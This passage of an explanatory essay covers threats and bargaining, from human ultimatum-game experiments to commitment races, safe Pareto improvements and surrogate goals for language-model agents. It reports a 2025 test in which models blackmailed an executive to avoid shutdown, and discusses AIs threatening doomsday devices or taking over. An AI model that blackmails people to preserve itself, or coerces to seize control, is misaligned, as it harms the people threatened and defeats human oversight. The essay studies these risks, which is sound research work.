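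People also refuse less when refusing is less effective. In another experiment that CORE Econ describes, a proposer made the same offer to two responders and needed only one of them to accept. The average accepted offer fell from 43 per cent of the sum to 26 per cent. A responder who rejected a low offer could no longer be sure of punishing the proposer, because the other responder might accept it.

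### Announcing a refusal in advance

In all these games, the responder stays silent until an offer arrives. *Credible Threats*, a draft paper by Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), tested what happens when the responder can speak first. In one version of the game, the first player can take 7 dollars and leave the second player 13, or grab 17 and leave 3. After a grab, the second player can accept the 3 dollars or punish the first player by reducing both payoffs to zero. In some sessions, the second player could send a message before the first player chose.

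Warnings of punishment changed what people expected and deterred grabbing. If both players had cared only about money, the first player would have grabbed regardless of the message. People also punished more often when they had been able to send messages. This suggests that announcing a refusal can make it more believable even without a law, a reputation or a binding commitment.

The researchers explain this by frustration. Someone who expects 13 dollars and gets only 3 becomes angry, and may pay to hurt the person responsible. Punishing costs the second player 3 dollars and the first player 17, so it is worthwhile if the angry player values each dollar of harm at about 18 cents or more. Issuing the warning raises the second player's own expectations, so a grab makes them angrier and more likely to punish. By the formula, the second player could accept up to 41 per cent of grabs without making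 them profitable, so an announced policy of sometimes punishing could in principle work here too.

### How language models bargain

Companies increasingly let language models act on their own, so it matters whether models respond to incentives in the same way. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, had six models play the ultimatum game for sums from $10 to $10,000. They told each model whether it was playing for itself or advising a person, and whether its opponent was a human or another AI. They ran each combination at least 50 times and cleared the model's memory between runs.

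The models' offers varied widely. GPT-5 mini offered 7.5 per cent of the sum on average, close to the theoretical minimum, while the smallest model, Llama 3.2, offered 68 per cent. A larger Llama model offered about 92 per cent when it played for itself but about 20 per cent when it advised a person. Four of the six models offered a smaller share as the sum grew. DeepSeek's model offered humans 27 percentage points more than it offered AIs, while Google's Gemma offered humans 24 points less.

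These models clearly distinguish between kinds of opponent, but the researchers told them only which kind they faced. A proposer that offers more to humans than to AIs may still ignore a human who says he will refuse a low offer half the time. One could test this by adding the responder's probability of refusing to the prompt and seeing whether the offers change. All the models except GPT-5 mini were small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, and much stronger models are now in use, so the exact percentages are probably a poor guide to how current systems bargain.

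Models can make threats as well as offers. In a fictional scenario that Anthropic published in 2025, a model in charge of a company's email learned that an executive planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Many models tried to blackmail him. The scenario tested whether models would make such a threat, not whether a target could deter them. A test of deterrence would vary what the emails revealed about the executive, so that in one version he had paid a previous blackmailer and in another he had gone straight to the police. If the model blackmailed him equally often in both versions, refusing would offer little protection against it.

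None of these experiments, with people or with models, directly tests giving in at random. When 45 per cent of responders accept 3 dollars, those responders may be people who always would, and the rest people who never would. A direct test would have each responder announce fixed odds of accepting and let a die decide. Experimenters could then compare the offers these responders received with the offers made to responders who always accepted and to those who always refused.

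### Letting others check the roll

If a target gives in to threats at random, with a set probability, outsiders can't tell from a single case whether it kept to that probability. Other threateners who hear that it gave in may conclude that threatening this target works.

They would need a long record to learn otherwise. Over ten threats, a target with a 25 per cent chance of giving in to each one has about an 8 per cent chance of giving in at least five times, and a target with a 50 per cent chance has about a 5 per cent chance of giving in no more than twice. Few people are threatened ten times, and those who are have already failed to deter much.

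The target can instead make each decision checkable by using a random number that neither side controls. It could publish its odds in advance and, when a threat arrives, name a lottery draw that has not yet taken place. If its policy is to give in 25 per cent of the time, it gives in when the last two digits of the winning number are between 00 and 24. Anyone can then check whether it followed the rule, even after a single case. A hash of the random number generator's starting value, like the one the employee offered his boss, is not quite enough, because the employee could have tried several values beforehand and picked one whose result he liked.

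If the threatener is willing to cooperate, the two sides don't need a lottery. The target picks a secret number between 0 and 99, combines it with a long random string, and sends the threatener a hash of the result. The string keeps the threatener from finding the number by trying all hundred. The threatener then names a number, the target reveals the secret, and the last two digits of the sum determine the outcome. Neither side can steer the result through its choice of number, because each chooses without knowing the other's. The target could still refuse to reveal a number it disliked, so the two sides should agree in advance what happens if it does.

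A checkable draw proves how the target decided, but the target still has to act on the result. For a government this may be the hardest part. Jenkins observes that a hostage's death can be a political disaster and that the public will also denounce concessions. A minister who let a lottery decide would risk both, and might have to tell a family that their relative was going to die because of the number drawn. A kidnapper who expects the minister to back down at that point will not be deterred by the published odds. The method seems better suited to a company handling a claim for money, or to a program that carries out the result automatically.

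## When the threatener commits first

A threatener can commit before it learns how the target will respond. If it commits to making its threat and carrying it out no matter how likely the target is to give in, the target can't change that, and a target that considers only the case at hand will give in.

The commenter who doubted that Samin's policy prevents threats had this symmetry in mind. Each side does well if it stands firm and the other adapts, and the calculations so far give no reason why the threatener should be the one to adapt.

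### Two stable outcomes

Suppose a target gets 0 if nobody threatens it, −10 if it yields to a threat, and −50 if it refuses and is punished. The threatener gets 0 without a threat, 10 if the target yields, and −5 if it has to punish. By the formula, the target can yield up to one time in three. The table shows the average payoffs, with the threatener's first.

| Threatener | Target always yields | Target yields just under one time in three | Target never yields |
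|---|---|---|---|
| Threatens only if it pays | 10, −10 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Threatens regardless | 10, −10 | about 0, about −37 | −5, −50 |

The policy in the middle column works perfectly against a threatener who responds to it. If the threatener ignores it, the threatener gains nothing, but the target loses about 37, compared with 10 if it always yielded.

This game has at least two Nash equilibria, which are pairs of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. In one, the target yields less than one time in three and the threatener makes no threats. In another, the threatener threatens regardless and the target always yields. In that case, a target who started refusing would lose 50 instead of 10, and a threatener who stopped threatening would give up 10. Working out which equilibrium the players will reach is called equilibrium selection, and it requires more than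 the definition of an equilibrium.

The 10-dollar game has the same problem. Suppose each player commits in advance to a demand, and both get what they demanded if the total is no more than 10 dollars. If one demands 9 and the other demands 1, neither can gain by changing only their own demand. Asking for more would leave both with nothing, and asking for less would just get that player less. The same is true of 5 and 5, or any other pair that adds up to 10.

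Subgame perfection selects one outcome in the ultimatum game, but only by ruling out any refusal that the responder would regret once the offer arrived, which rules out the policy too.

Accepting at random doesn't get rid of the 9:1 split either. Against a proposer who offers 1 dollar no matter what, a responder who follows the policy averages about 56 cents, but would get the full dollar by always accepting. The proposer averages almost 5 dollars, so she loses very little by refusing to make a fair offer.

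Each side's best choice therefore depends on what it expects of the other. In the threat example, a target that always yields loses 10 whichever kind of threatener it meets. A target that follows the policy loses about 37 against threateners who don't adapt and nothing against those who do. The policy is therefore better if less than about 27 per cent of the threateners the target might face are the kind who don't adapt.

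The threatener can make a similar calculation. Suppose most targets follow a policy of yielding 30 per cent of the time, but some abandon it and give in when they see that a threatener has committed itself. A committed threatener loses half a point on average against targets that keep to the policy and gains 10 points from those that abandon it, so committing is worthwhile if more than about 5 per cent of targets abandon it. That threshold would be 17 per cent if the policy were to yield only 20 per cent of the time, and 33 per cent if it were never to yield. A threatener therefore risks little by committing when targets yield at a rate just below the limit.

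In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit described an extreme case in which two people share a desert island and one has a bomb that could destroy it. The bomber makes himself into someone who always carries out his threats, and forces the other to work for him. The other escapes by visibly becoming someone who always ignores threats. Parfit thought the bomber was foolish not to have threatened to ignore this change. That threat might have prevented the escape, so the result depends on whether the bomber thinks of it before the other person changes. In Parfit's story, the bomber later forgets about the change and demands a coconut. The other refuses, and the bomber blows them both up. Parfit thought it had been rational to become a person who ignores threats but irrational to refuse the coconut, a distinction that is inconsistent with LDT.

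### Treating a committed threatener like any other

Samin argues that the target should do exactly what it would have done without the commitment. He imagines a player who behaves like a stone with the word "Threat" written on it. If this player makes a low offer, the responder should accept it as often as it would accept the same offer from anyone else. If the responder accepted low offers more often from players like this, other players would have a reason to commit in the same way.

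Samin also argues that it doesn't matter who moved first. A target that learns of a commitment before deciding anything can still decide as if it hadn't, if using the information would only encourage people to make such commitments. It doesn't need to have bound itself beforehand, just as an LDT traveller needs no prior commitment to pay the driver on reaching town. Samin adds that in many games the target will give in most of the time anyway, so a commitment made by mistake usually does limited damage. He expects smart agents not to bother committing, since it gains the threatener nothing.

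Yudkowsky gave much the same reply in an earlier discussion. He thought that races to commit would occur only between agents who "act like idiots" when an opponent seems committed. If someone demanded 6 dollars from him, he would agree slightly less than five times in six, however early they committed. He was especially suspicious of any argument in which the agent that thinks less ends up with 9 dollars. He recommended doubting such arguments, just as he had doubted that two perfectly rational agents who understood each other would have to betray each other in a prisoner's dilemma, where both would do better by cooperating. That earlier doubt had led him to devise timeless decision theory, a forerunner of LDT.

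Another participant in that discussion described a more sophisticated proposer, who finds out what the responder considers fair and punishes the responder for every dollar by which that differs from her own standard. A responder who adjusted to her would adopt her standard. Yudkowsky replied that smart agents would not play in a way that rewards opponents for being one step more sophisticated, and that he would refuse anything less than 9 dollars from an opponent who tried it. The critic pointed out that whoever refuses also loses money, and that not rewarding sophistication is itself an idea of fairness, which other agents may not share.

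Samin and Yudkowsky are right that commitment gains a threatener nothing against a target who really follows the policy. But a threatener who commits before it knows what kind of target it will meet may have made a reasonable bet that most targets would give in, even though the bet turned out badly. In the example, a target who meets such a threatener and sticks to the policy still loses about 37.

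### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, warned that agents may want to commit as soon as possible, and that committing too soon can be disastrous. The danger arises among what he calls consequentialists, agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, regardless of whether someone maliciously arranged their options. They give in to anyone who has already committed, so each wants to commit first. If two agents both hurry, they may commit to incompatible demands.

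An agent can commit first by acting earlier, or by committing before it has thought about what the other will do. It may want to do the latter because once it has worked out what the other will do, it may adapt to it. In the discussion under his post, Kokotajlo agreed with Yudkowsky that properly rational agents would probably handle this well. He was less confident about the AIs that people will actually build. Developers might give them a standard theory under which they respond as well as possible to whatever the other side does, or the AIs might make commitments at an early and foolish stage of their development.

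One commenter observed that a commitment is useless unless the other side learns of it. In a game of chicken, a driver who throws away the steering wheel gains nothing if the other driver is blindfolded. If both are blindfolded, neither has a reason to throw away the wheel. Kokotajlo replied that the drivers could still crash if each wrongly believed the other was probably watching. A target can refuse to listen to threats, but it can't be sure the threatener will expect this.

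*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a more optimistic post about artificial superintelligence, accepts that two agents who commit before looking at each other's commitments may both end up carrying out their threats. But it argues that they don't have to hurry, because an agent's deadline comes when it reads and verifies the other side's commitments, or when something similar happens. Until then, it can think the problem through.

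The problem with this reply is that an agent can learn about its opponent just by thinking. In *Updatelessness doesn’t solve most problems*, Soto (2024) notes that guessing another player's move is a crude way of simulating that player, and that even considering the game's basic incentives can reveal something about them. An agent that is afraid of adapting to its opponent might therefore stop thinking and commit.

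### Deciding as if one had not learned

Samin's advice to disregard the timing of a commitment relies on updatelessness, which means following the policy that looked best before you learned some piece of information. In Soto's example, someone tosses a coin and will pay you $1,000 if it lands tails, but only if you would have paid them $100 had it landed heads. Before the toss, being willing to pay is worth $450 on average. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses you $100. An updateless agent pays anyway, because that was the best policy before the toss. In the same way, an updateless target can refuse a blackmailer after the threat has arrived.

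But an updateless agent has to decide which information to act on, and information about an opponent is both useful and risky. A driver who plans to watch the other car and swerve if it keeps going straight will never crash, but anyone who knows about this plan will keep going straight. To avoid this, the driver could act on an early guess about the other driver, who may do the same. Soto quotes his collaborator Abram Demski, who called the result "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

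In Samin's game of chicken, where each driver loses 100 points in a crash, driving straight is the better choice for anyone more than about 95 per cent sure that the other will swerve. If two updateless drivers both start out 96 per cent sure of this, they will both drive straight and crash, even though each chose well given what they believed. They would avoid the crash if they had the right beliefs about each other, but being updateless doesn't give them those beliefs.

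Soto doubts that superintelligent agents would solve this problem, because an agent that understands more game theory also faces opponents who understand more, and has to predict their more complicated reasoning. He thought it less likely than not that most superintelligences would settle on the same degree of updatelessness, or that they would easily reach good agreements without falling into commitment races.

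DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, criticizes the policy most directly. He argues that making a fair demand and rejecting unfair ones in proportion to their unfairness solves the problem only if one of two assumptions holds.

One is that nearly all agents capable of high-stakes bargaining will follow this advice, perhaps because they all see that it is the best way to reason. But what works best in bargaining depends on whom an agent has dealt with, so agents with different histories could learn different lessons. Even if they endorsed the same decision theory, they might model the situation differently or notice different evidence about each other.

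The other assumption is that the opponent will respond to the policy by making a fair demand. DiGiovanni asks why we should be confident of this, since a target who follows the policy deliberately avoids adapting to its opponent, and the opponent may avoid adapting for the same reason. He still expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, partly because more opponents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one, but he thinks people are too confident that they will.

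The same post raises a problem for Yudkowsky's 2013 rule, under which two agents who disagree about fairness offer each other increasingly wasteful compromises until they meet. DiGiovanni imagines a well-meaning AI called Friendly and a hostile one called Clippy. Clippy is confident that Friendly will back down if the alternative is a costly fight. If Clippy agrees to use the rule, Friendly will know that no such fight can happen and may demand more than it otherwise would. So Clippy refuses. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand, but Clippy would need to know what Friendly would have demanded after a refusal to check that promise.

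### A model of bargaining between AIs

In June 2026 DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, published *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, which allows for these manoeuvres. The model divides an interaction between two AIs, Alice and Bob, at a time T.

Before T, each agent can do one of three things at any moment:

1. It can credibly commit to limits on how it will bargain, such as never accepting less than half. The limits can be indirect. Alice might hand the remaining decisions to a successor, or bind herself to follow a particular decision theory.
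2. It can open or close a channel through which it would learn about the other's commitments, such as a server that both trust.
3. It can prepare, by thinking more or by developing new ways to make commitments and check them.

Each agent eventually commits to a single program, a procedure that determines what the agent will demand and what it will do if the talks fail. The program can depend on the other agent's program. For example, Alice's might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would eventually accept, and otherwise insist on at least half and fight if they disagree. T is the first moment at which both agents know which program the other has chosen. It depends on how quickly they choose and verify programs, not on an outside deadline.

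After T, the agents report their demands and what they will do if bargaining fails. If the demands are compatible, they divide the resource accordingly. If Alice insists on 50 per cent and Bob on 70, bargaining fails and each does what it said it would do, which may mean leaving the resource alone or starting a conflict.

In this model, the random policy is a program that accepts a bad offer with a certain probability. The model adds the period before T, when an agent chooses both what to know and what to commit to. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet prove to Bob that she will. Bob might use the delay to commit to a high demand. Alice could close her channel so that Bob's commitments can't influence her, which would give him less reason to make them. Bob could close his for the same reason, and then neither would see the other's commitments.

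The model leaves out some things that matter to a target. It assumes that every commitment is fully credible, that neither agent has private information, and that only two agents meet, so reputation plays no part. But it doesn't assume that the agents share a decision theory, commit at the same time or have accurate beliefs about each other.

A reader of *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggested that clashing demands need not ruin both sides. Suppose each agent commits to taking 51 per cent and to destroying whatever the other takes above 49 per cent, plus another half a percentage point for every point its own share falls below 51. If both follow this rule, they end up with 47 per cent each and waste only 6. Without the extra punishment, an agent who demanded 70 per cent would never end up with less than 49, so it could make that demand of everyone it met and lose nothing.

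### Why the agents may not reach an equilibrium

If Alice and Bob can make commitments that depend on each other's programs, it seems they should always be able to avoid a clash. DiGiovanni's later post *Taboo “equilibrium”* (2026) examines three ways they might try.

Bob could look at Alice's program before choosing his own, but Alice can anticipate this. If Bob looks, he is probably planning to fit his demands around hers, so she benefits from including a clause that demands more from anyone who looked first. Bob can foresee the clause, and may prefer to commit without looking and risk a fight. In the threat example, the threatener would commit to threatening any target who had checked the threatener's program before settling on a policy.

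Bob could instead commit without looking, but to a program that lowers its demands if they clash with Alice's. Alice's program can still demand more from any program that would back down, so Bob's willingness to avoid conflict encourages higher demands, just as it does when he looks first.

They might also coordinate without communicating if they reason so similarly that each can treat its own choice as settling the other's. DiGiovanni's earlier objection applies here, since two agents can accept the same decision theory and still reason differently about a particular case. Even if they reasoned identically, they might have different evidence.

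DiGiovanni recommends predicting what agents will do by asking what each is likely to believe about the other, and which commitment would then look best to it. Predicting a Nash equilibrium normally means assuming that the agents have correct expectations about each other, but here an agent may have good reason to avoid learning what it would need to know to form them. He doesn't claim that a clash is inevitable, or that rational agents ought to risk one.

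He considers several objections. Rational agents might learn to predict each other from past behaviour, but that behaviour may come from encounters with much lower stakes, when the agents also had different beliefs about others. They might predict each other by introspection, but probably only within groups of agents that think very similarly. Another objection is that people's behaviour already fits equilibrium models, but he replies that it often doesn't, even in simple games.

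He also warns against explaining an agent's behavior by saying that it "doesn't want to be exploited" or wants to punish unfairness. We need to say why the agent expects refusing to have good results. The random policy is easy to justify if the target expects most threateners to take the policy's odds into account. If the target doesn't expect this, the unfairness of the demand isn't enough to justify the policy.

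### What might favour the target

The commenter who raised the symmetry objection thought cooperation among targets might break the symmetry. A threatener usually has many possible victims. If 100 targets in the example all yield 30 per cent of the time, a threatener who commits to threatening every one loses about 50 points in total. Targets who can recognise a committed threatener might do more than refuse. Kokotajlo suggested that bullies could end up in many damaging fights, or that others might join forces against them in advance.

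He also found some reassurance in human history. People in some cultures swore binding oaths and lost a lot of status if they broke them, yet those societies developed ideas of fairness that let people with different interests get along. Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, was less reassured. He pointed out that people give in to threats quite often and AIs that learn from people may do the same. Human exploiters have to keep their victims alive and fairly content, whereas a superintelligent one could demand that its victims build an AI to serve it and then let that AI take over.

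Formal models can also favour a particular outcome if they specify in more detail how commitment works. Dutta (2023) studied bargainers whose commitments hold because there is a penalty for backing down, and whose demands determine how strongly they are committed. When the penalty is very large, the model predicts a single result, the Kalai solution, in which the two sides' gains are in a fixed ratio. (This differs from the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.) Bargainers who know each other well agree immediately, but the model also has equilibria in which agreement comes late. We can't assume that two strangers who commit to threats before they meet would do as well.

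Other differences favour the threatener. In the example, if the target refuses, it loses 50 and the threatener loses only 5, so being wrong about who will give way hurts the threatener less. A participant in the discussion with Kokotajlo thought that only an agent with extreme values and little to lose would gamble like this, but added that we don't know what misaligned AIs will want. Soto saw arguments in both directions. Agents who always commit aggressively may do very well a few times and then destroy themselves, while those who always adapt may survive but lose most of what they own.

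None of these considerations is decisive. Cooperation among targets seems the most promising, because it changes the threatener's payoffs directly, but the targets have to organise it before the threatener commits.

### What logical decision theory can prove

No accepted formal version of LDT determines who adapts to whom. A reader asked Samin whether he could state LDT precisely enough to derive his results mathematically, and another recalled hearing Yudkowsky call this an open problem. Samin answered only that he would be moderately surprised if updateless or functional decision theory preferred some other policy.

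Functional decision theory takes as given how the agent's computation is related to everyone else's, and derives the best policy from that. According to Soto, an agent that uses it can therefore still fall into a commitment race if its beliefs at the time favour committing without further thought. He and Demski tried to build a theory in which an agent could keep learning and still get the benefits of ignoring what it had learned. They found that they still had to choose which information the agent should act on, because the theory didn't determine it.

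In the discussion with Yudkowsky, Wei Dai said he had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and could not turn Yudkowsky's reasoning about 5 and 6 dollars into even an informal general theory. He thought the answer might be a mixture of racing and trading in which everyone tries to be as clever as they can. Kokotajlo suspected that no simple decision theory would do well among many different agents who can learn about one another and change themselves. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic structural problem he did not know how to solve, and said he had only been describing properties he thought a solution must have. Samin's claim that it is never a good idea to threaten an LDT agent is therefore a conjecture about a theory that nobody has finished.

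## Limiting the damage when a threat is carried out

A target that sometimes refuses to give in will sometimes be punished for it. In the example from the last section, the target loses 10 points if it yields and 50 if it refuses, while the threatener gains 10 from a concession and loses 5 by punishing a refusal. If the target yields 30 per cent of the time, the threatener loses points on average by making threats. But if a threatener makes a threat anyway and punishes refusals, the target loses 38 points on average, 35 of them from punishments.

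Yielding more often would reduce the losses from threats that are carried out, but it would make threats profitable. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) keeps the chance of yielding the same and changes what happens after a refusal. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if this holds no matter which strategies the parties were going to use. The parties can therefore agree to an SPI without predicting how the bargaining would have gone or sharing a view of what is fair.

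Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, developed the idea for people who leave their decisions to representatives. They imagine two countries that hand a dispute to two commissions, each able to see the other's instructions. Even if the commissions are brilliant strategists, they may fail to settle on the same outcome, so the dispute could end in war. Neither country knows what the commissions will do, but the countries can give them new instructions that keep the dispute's strategic structure and make a clash less harmful. If the commissions handle the new dispute as they would have handled the old one, both countries end up at least as well off as under the original instructions.

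### Surrogate goals

Caspar Oesterheld first proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann coined the term in a blog post the next year, and Yudkowsky independently thought of something similar.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, give a simple example. Bob has an AI agent that makes decisions for his business. Alice wants him out of the local market, and could threaten to spend $100 on adverts attacking him. A surrogate goal would protect Bob as follows:

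1. Before Alice makes any threat, Bob gives his agent an extra goal, which is to stop Alice from burning her own money. The agent minds this slightly more than it minds the adverts, so a threat to burn $98 is as likely to make it yield as a threat to spend $100 on adverts.
2. Bob lets Alice verify that the agent really has this goal.
3. Alice now has a slightly cheaper threat that works equally well, so she threatens to burn $98.
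4. The agent yields as often as it would have yielded to the adverts. If it refuses, Alice burns her money and Bob is unharmed.

We can apply the same discount to the numerical example. Punishing the target lowers the threatener's payoff by 5, so let carrying out the surrogate threat lower it by 4.9. The target yields 30 per cent of the time in either case.

| | Threatener's average | Target's average |
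|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Original threat | 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.50 | −0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 50 = −38 |
| Surrogate threat | 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 4.9 = −0.43 | −0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 0 = −3 |

The target's payoffs count only what its principal, the person it acts for, cares about. Making a threat still leaves the threatener worse off, so the policy of yielding 30 per cent of the time still deters threats. A threatener who makes one anyway loses slightly less by aiming it at the surrogate goal, and the target then loses 3 points instead of 38. Always yielding loses the target 10 points, so without the surrogate goal the policy is better only if fewer than about 26 per cent of threateners would ignore it. With the surrogate goal, the policy is better even against a threatener who ignores it.

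The threatener must lose almost as much by carrying out the surrogate threat as by carrying out the original. If they lost only 4 points, they would gain 0.2 points on average by making the surrogate threat, and the surrogate goal would have created a reason to threaten. At this rate of yielding, the loss has to stay above about 4.3 points.

It is hard to make the surrogate threat slightly cheaper to carry out than the original if the target doesn't know what the original would cost the threatener. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* lists this kind of private information as a main obstacle. Suppose the target assumes the original threat costs 5 to carry out, so it adopts a surrogate goal that makes burning 4.9 an equally effective threat. If the true cost is 1, the threatener will ignore the surrogate goal because doing the real harm is much cheaper.

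A threatener may also ignore the surrogate goal out of incompetence or because it doubts that the goal is genuine. The target could encourage it to threaten the surrogate goal instead by giving in less often to threats against the original goal. But Oesterheld and colleagues point out that if the threatener hasn't noticed the surrogate goal, this policy leads to more refusals and more real harm to the target.

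Bob is also tempted to cheat. Once Alice aims her threats at the surrogate goal, he would do best if his agent refused all of them, since refusing does him no harm. If Alice expects this, she will go back to the adverts. So Bob has to leave the decision to an agent that really minds the burning, and Alice has to be able to see that he has done so.

### Simulated conflict

A surrogate goal changes one party's preferences. Another approach is for two parties who might fight to agree to simulate the fight and abide by the result. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, plans to cite single combat as a historical precedent, along with counting coup, in which a warrior won honour by touching an enemy and getting away. He adds that the comparisons have important limits.

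Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 100 units of a resource, and an equal split is fair. Alice may demand 80. If Bob refuses, they fight. The fight destroys 80 units, and each has an even chance of winning the remaining 20, so each gets 10 on average. If Bob yields to the demand half the time, Alice averages 45 and Bob 15. Alice would do better to propose an equal split and get 50.

Now suppose they agree to simulate the fight and give the winner all 100 units, so each averages 50 when they fight. If Alice demands 80 and Bob still yields half the time, she averages 65 and he averages 35. Both averages are 20 units higher than if the fights were real, but Alice now does better by demanding 80 than by being fair. With a surrogate goal, the threatener still suffers nearly the full loss when the target refuses. A simulated fight removes most of that loss, so the same chance of yielding may no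 longer deter threats.

To prevent this, the parties must commit to bargaining as though a refusal still led to a real fight. Alice then has to compare 45 with 50 when choosing her demand, so she proposes the equal split. Alternatively, Alice could destroy 80 units whenever she won the simulated fight. She would still average 10 from a refusal and 45 from the demand, while Bob would average 35. This would still count as an SPI because she would be no worse off than after a real fight, but she would have little reason to agree to it.

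DiGiovanni describes a more general method called renegotiation. In his example, two AIs are negotiating over the values of a successor. The first demands a 50 per cent share. The second demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if the first refuses. Each submits a program with these rules:

1. If the other side's program does not allow renegotiation, follow the original strategy.
2. If it does, make the same demand as in the original strategy.
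3. If the demands clash, propose an outcome that is better for both, and accept it if the other side proposes the same one.

Here both programs propose that each AI try to take over without using a doomsday device. Their demands still add up to 130 per cent, so they clash, but the clash does less damage.

### Why an agent might decline

A party may have reason to refuse an SPI even if everyone prefers the new outcome. An SPI makes the parties better off only compared with the strategies they feed into it, and the prospect of an SPI may change those strategies, as with Alice's higher demand in the simulated fight. Bob might refuse to join because he expects Alice to demand more if a clash would do less harm. Insurers face the same problem, known as moral hazard, when people who are covered against a loss take less care to avoid it.

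Bob might also worry about opponents who don't join. They could take his wish to soften conflicts as a sign that he fears conflict, and bargain harder. They might do so even if his program would treat them no more gently, because they may look only at whether he uses SPIs at all. An agent that opts out, by contrast, could seem aggressive and win concessions.

The parties may also want different SPIs. Avoiding the fight saves 80 units. Alice might propose a simulation she expects to win, while Bob proposes an equal division. Either proposal could leave both better off than a real fight, but if each insists on their own, they fight anyway. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. It resembles the original bargaining problem, although the parties already agree that they want to avoid the damage.

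The usual answer to the worry about higher demands is participation independence. An agent's strategy is participation-independent if it makes the same demands whether or not the other side joins the SPI. If Alice's strategy has this property, joining does not worsen Bob's bargaining position.

Some researchers want a stricter condition, which DiGiovanni provisionally calls foreknowledge independence. It requires an agent to make the demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that the other side would not join. Suppose Alice demands 60 per cent from everyone because she expects most opponents to use SPIs, but would have demanded only 50 if she had known that Bob wouldn't. Her demand doesn't depend on Bob's choice, so she meets the first condition but not the stricter one. Her higher demand could cause a real fight with Bob if he stays out. DiGiovanni isn't sure agents need the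 stricter condition, but it seems a sensible precaution for an agent that will meet opponents who have never heard of SPIs.

### When joining is in each agent's interest

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives conditions under which agents avoid all three problems. In the paper's model, players submit programs that can read each other's code and renegotiate. Under its assumptions, each player prefers a program that is willing to renegotiate, and no player does worse than in its least favorite efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no player could do better without another doing worse. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton) describes the payoff guarantee more simply: each player gets at least as much as it would from the trade it likes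 least.

In Samin's game of chicken, a driver's worst efficient outcome is to swerve while the other goes straight, and lose 1 point. The result would therefore limit each driver's loss to 1 point when both insist on going straight, instead of the 100 points each would lose in a crash. It doesn't guarantee anything better, so neither driver can count on the 2 points that Samin considered fair.

The result avoids the selection problem because each player can offer a set of fallback outcomes. If a player offers only fallbacks that are no better for the opponent than giving in completely, the offers do not reward the opponent for holding out. If both players offer every such fallback, their sets overlap, and they can settle on an outcome in the overlap without first agreeing on a particular one.

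The proof rests on several assumptions, which DiGiovanni examines in the agenda:

- The agents choose their commitments independently, so neither can influence the other by announcing its commitment first. Unpublished work at the Center suggests that the main argument may not need this assumption, but DiGiovanni wants to check it more carefully.
- An agent that joins doesn't expect those who stay out to punish it by bargaining harder. The argument for this is that the agent can withhold its fallback from anyone who does so, which would defeat the purpose of bargaining harder.
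- Each agent can verify what the other's program would have done in other circumstances. Otherwise it can't tell whether the other raised its demands because of the SPI.

The second assumption has a known weakness. One of the published algorithms offers the fallback unconditionally, which the other side can exploit. In the game of chicken, a driver who was sure of losing no more than 1 point in a clash would have no reason to swerve. DiGiovanni thinks the algorithm should offer the fallback only under certain conditions. He thinks this looks easy to arrange, but he had not yet confirmed it formally.

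The third assumption is hard to meet with neural networks, because it is hard to prove how they would behave in hypothetical cases. Surrogate goals might avoid this difficulty. If Bob gives his agent a surrogate goal and leaves every decision to it, Alice may need to verify only that the goal was changed. Whether that is enough is still an open question, and even verifying a neural network's goal would be difficult with present methods.

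### Giving a language model a surrogate goal

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tested whether language models can treat a surrogate threat like a real one. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the money it would have spent on spreading the rumours. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending $100 baking pineapple pizzas.

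Some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made the test trivial, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers therefore used a more elaborate prompt, which made the responses more varied and included an instruction to ignore pointless threats. They then sampled 20 responses to each threat and compared how often a model gave in to the surrogate threat with how often it had originally given in to the real one.

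They tried four methods:

- A prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, taught GPT-3.5 to answer surrogate threats as it answered real ones. In the main runs it trained on 69 scenarios and faced the other 32 in the test.
- A three-step procedure asked the model whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, had it rewrite any such threat as a real one, and then asked for a response to the rewritten version. Each step took place in a separate conversation.
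- A variant of this procedure used a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

The separate conversations matter because a model that knows it faces a surrogate threat may also realise that refusing would not harm its user. In the last step, the model sees only what looks like an ordinary threat.

Fine-tuning reproduced the original behaviour most closely. The three-step procedure did almost as well, and the simple prompt did much worse. Neither of the two better methods noticeably changed how models responded to real threats. The three-step results for GPT-3.5 are less reliable because the model refused so many of the rewriting tasks that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable answers.

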